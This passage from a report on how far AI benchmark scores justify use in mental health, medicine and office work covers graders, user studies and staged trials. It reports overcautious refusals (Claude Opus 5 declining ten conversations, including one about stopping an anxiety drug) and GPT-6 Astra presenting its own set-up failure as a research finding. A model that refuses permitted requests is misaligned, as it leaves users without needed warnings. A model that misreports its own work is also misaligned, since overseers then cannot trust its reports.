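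SIM-VAIL also shows most clearly how much experts differ. When 27 clinicians rated single exchanges for concerning behaviour, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings was only 0.41. The grader's correlation with a clinician was 0.49, which Weilnhammer and colleagues take to show that it is at least as reliable as a clinician's judgement. That may be right, but when experts agree this little, the rating itself needs improving. Scoring how "concerning" an exchange is from 1 to 10 requires much more interpretation than checking whether the model "asks directly about suicidal thoughts".

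### A mental health version of HealthBench

AI companies already report HealthBench scores, but HealthBench doesn't label its conversations by medical field, so a good score may say little about mental health. Flathers and colleagues therefore picked out the relevant conversations in HealthBench-Psych, released in August 2026. Their method would work for other specialties too:

1. A language model read all 5,000 conversations. It labelled 378 as relevant to mental health, 263 as borderline and 4,359 as not relevant.
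2. Three clinicians reviewed the 641 relevant and borderline conversations, mixed with 150 that the model had rejected. They didn't know which were which. A conversation stayed if at least two of them wanted it.
3. They kept 587 of the 641 and also 9 of the 150 rejects. That 6% suggested that the model had missed too many, because the researchers had set a limit of 5%.
4. Another model searched the remaining rejects with a rubric based on the kinds of conversation missed. It found 81 candidates, and the clinicians kept 14 of them.
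5. This second review included 25 new rejects as controls. The clinicians wanted one of them, or 4%, so the search ended.

The result is 587 + 9 + 14 = 610 conversations. The concealed controls are the best part of the design, because without them nobody would know what the first model had missed. But 25 controls are too few for the final check. With one hit in 25, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 20%. Flathers and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the excluded conversations, or roughly 250, concern mental health by a liberal standard. These omissions may not affect the ranking of models much, since the ranking was the same before and after the last 14 conversations were added.

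Only 19 of the 610 conversations are mainly about suicide or self-harm. The largest group, with 112, concerns mental health around pregnancy and birth. The model writes just one reply, at the end of a fixed conversation, so the benchmark can't test whether the model would return to a worrying remark later. The score gives some evidence of how well a model handles everyday questions about anxiety or medication, but very little about how it handles crises.

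Twenty models answered every conversation, and graders from three companies marked the same stored replies. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Graded by GPT-4.1 | Graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.695 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.689 | 0.598 | 0.585 | 0.624 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.680 | 0.598 | 0.582 | 0.620 |
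| Grok 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.593 | 0.564 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.672 | 0.588 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.669 | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.591 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.652 | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.568 |

The graders ranked the 20 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much higher scores than the others. If a clinic required a score of 0.65, all seven models would pass with Gemini as the grader and none would pass with either of the others. Each grader at first appeared to score its own company's models unusually, but this effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how high or low each grader scored overall.

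The top five models are statistically tied. Claude Opus 5 would have the highest score, 0.631, without the ten conversations it refused to answer. Several of those refusals look like mistakes. One user asked if it was safe to stop taking an anxiety drug suddenly. Doing so is dangerous with some of these drugs, and a refusal leaves the user without that warning.

Three newer models scored lower than the models Flathers and colleagues call their predecessors: Kimi K3 trailed K2.6 by 0.059, Fable 5 trailed Opus 5 by 0.029, and GPT-5.6 Sol trailed GPT-5.5 by 0.014. The GPT gap could easily be chance. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 5 may not be fair, because Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which suggests that Opus and Fable are separate lines. Kimi's drop is harder to dismiss, but it could mean either that its replies got worse or only that they got shorter, since most of the points in HealthBench's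 rubrics are given for including something. The replies are public, so anyone could compare their lengths and ask clinicians which they prefer.

The subset also may not measure anything separate from general medical skill. With the same grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on the subset and 0.48 on all of HealthBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.499 and 0.52. A developer can get the mental health score by filtering existing results, and it's worth reporting, but it may repeat the overall score.

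### Where automatic graders fall short

An automatic grader can be reliable on one quality and unreliable on another. In MentalAlign-70k, Badawi and colleagues had three experts with psychiatric training rate replies to 1,000 counselling questions from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Four automatic graders, all from 2024 or 2025, rated the same replies. The table compares their ratings with the experts' on four of the qualities. Consistency is 1 when a grader separates the nine models just as the experts do, and near 0 when its ratings are unrelated to theirs.

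| Quality | Grader's mean minus experts' mean | Consistency with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

All four graders overrated empathy by more than half a point, perhaps because they credit phrases such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this" even when the reply misses what troubles the person. They still ranked the models on empathy much as the experts did, but with only nine models the uncertainty is large.

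Safety shows the opposite pattern, with small average errors but poor consistency. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may need expertise the graders lack. A simpler explanation is that the models differed little in safety. The experts' average safety ratings for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, so small errors were enough to change the order, whereas ratings for guidance ran from 3.07 to 4.51. Either way, these safety scores are no basis for choosing a model. To find out whether the graders can recognise danger, the researchers would have to add some clearly dangerous replies.

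Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, used only human graders. Two experts with psychiatric training rated 4,500 replies by the same nine models on six qualities. The average rating was 4.89 for safety and 4.03 for empathy. Of the replies by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, 0.6% were rated 3 or lower for safety and 45.6% were rated 3 or lower for empathy. The study concludes that these models' main weakness is a lack of emotional attunement, and that overt harm is rare.

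But none of the six qualities covers whether a reply included questions about danger. One user in the study felt that nothing was real, had troubling thoughts about harming others, and feared losing control. Replies from GPT-4o and two other models received nearly perfect ratings. A clinician would want to know whether those thoughts involved a particular person or a plan, but a reply could get top marks without including a question about either.

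K-Bench reports almost the opposite, with scores of 99.8 for supportive conversation and 79.9 for exploration. It tested newer models, which may explain some of the difference in warmth. K-Bench also used GPT-4o as its grader, which overrated empathy more than any other grader in MentalAlign-70k. But GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus on supportive conversation in K-Bench, so the criteria there may just be easy to meet. Before a developer concludes that a model is warm enough, people who have sought help should read some of its conversations.

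### Criteria for replies to people with psychosis

People with psychosis may hear or see things that others don't, or hold delusions, which are beliefs that evidence doesn't change. A chatbot that agrees with everything can make these symptoms worse. In one test, a user described having special powers and being hunted by forces that looked like green shadows. Meta's Llama model suggested that the user put up a "physical or metaphysical" barrier against them.

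Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, developed seven yes-or-no criteria for judging replies to users who express delusions. They began with a published framework for judging whether AI tools are ready for mental health care and consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists. Each criterion describes a fault: labelling or diagnosing the user, validating the delusion, embellishing it, challenging it, failing to suggest professional help, giving any advice other than to seek that help, or keeping the conversation going.

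The researchers tried the criteria on three practice prompts and rewrote the definitions that raters disagreed on. Two people then separately graded 64 replies, which four models had given to 16 new prompts, and reached a kappa of 0.80. After the two settled their differences by discussion, the researchers compared three automatic graders with the agreed grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.75, and a majority vote of all three did no better, at 0.74. Gemini matched the agreed grades perfectly on whether a reply suggested professional help. The majority vote reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion, so experts should still grade that criterion.

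This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the criteria are right. The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. All 16 prompts came from people with psychosis, so a chatbot that urged every user to see a psychiatrist would do well on the referral criterion. Reese and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The content of the criteria is also open to dispute. The paper counts challenging a delusion as a fault, yet it cites guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to re-examine their beliefs. It also counts further questions about the content or consequences of a belief as a fault, while K-Bench rewards exploring risk. If the user who saw green shadows also heard them giving orders, a chatbot that asked whether they had told him to hurt anyone could gain points on K-Bench but lose them under this paper's criteria. Both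 rules are sensible for the cases they were written for. A benchmark that covers both kinds of case needs criteria that distinguish a question about safety from one that draws the person further into the delusion.

### A minimum design

A team that wants to test a chatbot for mental health support could start with this:

1. **Involve people who have needed such support.** They should help write the patient profiles and the rubric, as in K-Bench, and also read finished conversations and mark where they would have stopped talking. A clinician may approve of a crisis number in every reply, while someone in distress may feel that the chatbot is trying to get rid of them.
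2. **Use long conversations.** Twenty turns is a reasonable minimum, and patients with several problems need more. Some should reveal danger early, some late, and some only when the chatbot asks. A few should come back the next day, to see whether the chatbot follows up. Clinicians should check that the patients are believable when they are at risk, since that is where K-Bench has no evidence.
3. **Make about a third of the patients safe.** They should include people who sound alarming but aren't in danger, such as a student who says an exam is killing her, a widower who misses his wife, and a nurse with a question about overdoses. Report false alarms beside missed risks, because a chatbot can avoid missing anyone by treating everyone as suicidal.
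4. **Score the four abilities separately.** Within each, let the worst reply set the rating, and write each requirement as its own criterion, since bundled penalties distorted scores in MentalHealthBench. Take the risk level from the patient's profile as well as from the transcript, so that a chatbot can't escape a penalty by not asking.
5. **Include enough patients at risk.** About 300 without a single miss are needed to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. K-Bench's 160 could only show that it is below about 2%. At the scale of ChatGPT, missing 1% of the people who indicate a plan or intent would mean 12,000 people a week.
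6. **Keep clinicians on the safety scores.** An automatic grader can take over a criterion once it has caught deliberately dangerous replies on that criterion. Use graders from at least two companies, and clinicians who don't work for the company that makes the chatbot.
7. **Follow real users.** Before a wide release, invite a small group of adults to use the chatbot, with their consent to let clinicians read the conversations and step in. A week later, ask whether they contacted anyone for help, whether they felt better or worse, and whether they held anything back from the chatbot.

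Only the last step tests whether higher scores go with better results for people. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench measures how well a conversation fits the rubric, and that symptoms and help-seeking need separate studies. Suicide attempts are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference, so the team should choose more frequent outcomes, such as whether a person at risk spoke to a friend or a professional within a week. If users of the higher-scoring chatbot are no more likely to do so, the team should re-examine what its rubric gives points for.

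## What a score can and cannot justify

Suppose the clinics in the blood-test example choose a model that misses 1% of cases needing same-day hospital care, according to its published results. Nurses will read every draft, and the clinics assume the nurses will catch nine out of ten misses. About 200 patients a year send in reports that call for same-day care, so the clinics expect to overlook about one patient every five years.

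That forecast depends on four assumptions besides the score. The table adds one modest error at a time, using invented figures, and each row keeps the errors in the rows above it:

| Assumption | What the clinics find instead | Patients overlooked per year |
|---|---|---|
| All four hold | | 0.2 |
| The grader noticed every miss | It noticed half, so the model really missed 2% | 0.4 |
| The test items resemble patients' messages | Real messages are harder, and the model misses 4% | 0.8 |
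| Nurses catch nine misses out of ten | Busy nurses catch half | 4 |
| The clinics get 200 urgent reports a year | They serve an older population and get 300 | 6 |

Together the errors multiply the expected harm by 30, and the clinics couldn't have detected any of them from the score.

All four kinds of error happen in practice. HealthBench's rubrics caught only about a fifth of the clinical errors that researchers added to good answers. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, which tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data. Even the strongest models were unreliable on work that resembles everyday documentation. The biggest jump in the table comes from the nurses, and most benchmarks don't involve any users.

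### People using the models

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults living in the UK and asked each to imagine facing one or two of ten medical scenarios at home. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

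The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly web searches or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
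| Participant then lists one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The participants with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group. On naming conditions they did worse, since the control group's odds of listing a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. (The paper's abstract puts this more gently, as "no better than the control group".)

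Some of the loss occurred because participants gave the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another participant got the emergency number for Australia.

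The rest of the loss occurred after the model had given useful advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

Neither of the usual kinds of benchmark, exam questions and simulated users, predicted this. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers then repeated the study with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. This is a reason to be cautious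 about any benchmark built on simulated patients, including those for mental health.

The percentages are out of date, because all three models are old and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario could tell them, though they may be too frightened to describe it well. Three models are also too few to show whether MedQA ranks models correctly for this use. But the study does show that a team can't assume that a person using a model will score the same as the model working alone.

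Professionals can also fail to use much of a model's ability. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. The clinics therefore need to test their nurses and the model together.

### General models against clinical tools

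Hospitals also have to decide whether to buy a tool made for medicine or use a general model. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which *Nature Medicine* published with the referees' reports and the replies. The first version compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench. The general models did better, and GPT-5 came first.

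One referee thought the flaws in this design were too fundamental for minor revisions to fix. OpenAI built HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and an OpenAI model scored highest. Both benchmarks are public, so the models might have been trained on them. The researchers typed the questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through a programming interface, where hidden instructions and length limits may differ. No doctor checked the answers, and nobody looked for harmful advice.

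Vishwanath and colleagues responded with a substantially different study. They switched to newer general models, replaced the single grader with a panel of models from three companies, and added Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Most importantly, they built a new private test from 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT during their work. Three of twelve US physicians marked each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

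| System | Mean mark | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The same referee wanted the researchers to match the answers' length or format, but they declined because doctors have to use each tool's answers as they come. Leaving the answers unmatched is reasonable for a hospital comparing products, but it means the study can't show why one product did better. The referee still objected to using leading models both as test subjects and as graders ("We are being played by the tech companies"). Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the physicians' marks as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

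The physicians' marks are much better evidence than the original benchmark scores, but a hospital should examine them closely before it cancels a subscription. UpToDate's refusals could explain its low mark. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest possible mark, the answers UpToDate provided averaged (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81 = 3.68, about level with Gemini. A hospital whose doctors can easily look elsewhere might not mind the refusals. The questions may also favour general models, since clinicians chose to ask them of a general chatbot and may look up different things in a reference tool.

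The study found no significant difference in harmful content. But with only 100 questions, a system that gave no harmful answers could still have a true rate of up to 3%. The physicians could also leave notes on low-scoring answers, and in these they reported the omission of something critical to safety 12 times for OpenEvidence, three times for UpToDate and two to four times for each general model. Because the notes were optional, they don't give error rates, but they suggest that a larger test might find a difference.

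Other comparisons had different winners. One referee cited NOHARM, a clinical safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. In *Battle of the Bots*, which put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 tools, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best. *GastroGPT* reports that experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology at 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases and general models at 5.6 to 7.8, although the same study introduced the model. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. That study warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differed in age and size. On Med Evidence Bench, OpenEvidence came seventh on one set of cases and first on another.

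The title of the *Nature Medicine* paper is therefore accurate if readers notice that "on Medical Benchmarks" limits the claim. In early 2026, physicians preferred the general models' answers to questions that clinicians at one New York hospital system had put to a chatbot. A rural hospital with other questions would have to run its own comparison, and Vishwanath and colleagues recommend supplementing public benchmarks with tests based on an institution's own tasks.

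### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. But when Epoch AI gave the two models its own work to do and graded the results by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

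Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task, with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Astra was three points ahead on the index. In November, two models tied on the index but did not do equally well at the work.

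A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the rubric, but it doesn't show that the work is good enough to use. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't check the set-up might have published that finding.

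One likely reason for the mismatch is that the index averages abilities that a particular job uses unequally. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down one reading of the index, in which Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering. Another likely reason is that models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. They did worse on tasks that needed judgement, such as interpreting results.

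Fable 5.2 isn't necessarily better in every field, though. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields including finance, law and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. They built the benchmark themselves and chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

The 17-point gap is also less precise than it looks. If the difference between two models' scores varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with 11 tasks has a margin of about ±17 points for the average difference. The gap is then at the edge of what chance could produce. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing it makes sense for tracking progress, but the average then understates how much of the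 organisation's work a model can do.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still needed because the alternatives are slow and expensive. The Oxford study needed 1,298 people to test three models, which newer models had replaced by the time the paper appeared. Epoch AI's staff have to grade every piece of work themselves. With a benchmark, researchers can test 30 models on the same cases in a few days and repeat the test whenever a company changes its model. They can also keep the responses for a different grader to mark later.

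Benchmarks also reveal faults before anyone gets hurt, if they test the right task. In the Oxford study, the models working alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, and finding that out required no volunteers. A health service that had tested the models on what patients should do, instead of on exam questions, would have had good reason to keep them away from the public.

Large differences in scores do seem to reflect real differences in ability. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an AI's work on a real freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Some of the increase came from better software around the models,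 and the index is itself a benchmark. Still, such a rise would be surprising if the progress on other tests weren't real. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's October round, and they also trail the leading closed models on its cybersecurity index.

A poor score is usually more informative than a good one. A model that can't give the right advice from a tidy summary of the case will rarely do better with a worried patient who leaves out half of it, while a good score shows only that the model passed the easier test. OpenEvidence's results on Med Evidence Bench are an exception, so a buyer shouldn't reject a product for a low score on tasks unlike those it would be used for. Published scores are best used to draw up a shortlist.

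### Evidence in stages

Once the clinics have two or three candidates, they can run a *silent trial*, in which a model drafts replies to the clinics' own messages but no nurse or patient sees the drafts. The nurses answer as usual, and doctors later compare the two sets of replies. This tests whether the published results hold for local patients, laboratories and phone numbers. The clinics get only 200 urgent reports a year, so waiting for new ones would take too long. Three years of archived messages would supply the 600 or so needed for the clinics' original claim.

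A law firm could run the same kind of trial on closed cases, once it has removed anything written after the original advice and checked that its duty of confidentiality allows the trial. A bank knows which of its past borrowers defaulted, so it can compare the model's credit memos on old loans with real outcomes. But it has to be more careful here, because if a borrower's collapse made the news, the coverage may be in the model's training data. Loans to small private companies, or very recent loans, make a fairer test.

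*Supervised use* comes next, and it tests the nurses as well as the model. The clinics can decide at random which weeks the nurses get drafts, then compare missed emergencies and time per message between those weeks and the weeks when nurses write replies alone. They should also plant some drafts with known errors and have a second nurse stop any that the first one misses. Forty planted drafts are enough to tell whether the nurses catch about 90% of the errors or only half. If the nurses catch only half, the clinics might have them choose the level of urgency before seeing the draft. The clinics should agree in advance on what would end the trial, because people become reluctant to give up a tool that saves them an hour a day.

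After that, the clinics can use the model routinely and begin *monitoring* it. Each month a doctor reads a random sample of the replies, plus every reply to a patient who went to hospital within the following week. Dangerous errors are rare, so the random sample alone would catch few of them. When the supplier changes the model, the clinics test the new version on the archived messages before it drafts anything for patients.

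The stages can end with the clinics approving the model for only part of the job. If it does well on cholesterol results but badly on kidney function, they can use it for cholesterol and keep writing about kidney function themselves.

### Questions for a hospital, law firm or bank

A buyer can learn a lot about a published score by putting these questions to the supplier:

1. **Can we read some of the items?** Five complete items, with their rubrics, are usually enough to tell whether the organisation's own staff or clients would ever send such a request.
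2. **Who built the test, who graded it and who paid?** If the answer to all three is the company selling the model, the buyer should look for an independent result.
3. **Is this the product we would get?** The score may belong to a different version, a higher reasoning setting or a budget of $50 per task.
4. **How often did the model make an error that would seriously harm a client?** The buyer needs a count, the number of cases where such an error was possible, and some evidence that the grader can recognise one.
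5. **How did professionals do on the same tasks?** Their conditions matter as much as their score. The accountants who lost to Claude Opus 5, for example, had no colleagues to ask.
6. **Is the lead larger than the margin of error?** If not, price or ease of use is a better reason to choose.
7. **Has anyone tested it with users like ours?** Results from doctors are poor evidence about patients, and results from lawyers are poor evidence about people without one.
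8. **How long does it take to check the output?** A tax adviser who needs 40 minutes to find the mistakes in a memo that would take 45 minutes to write has saved five minutes, and only if the adviser finds them all.
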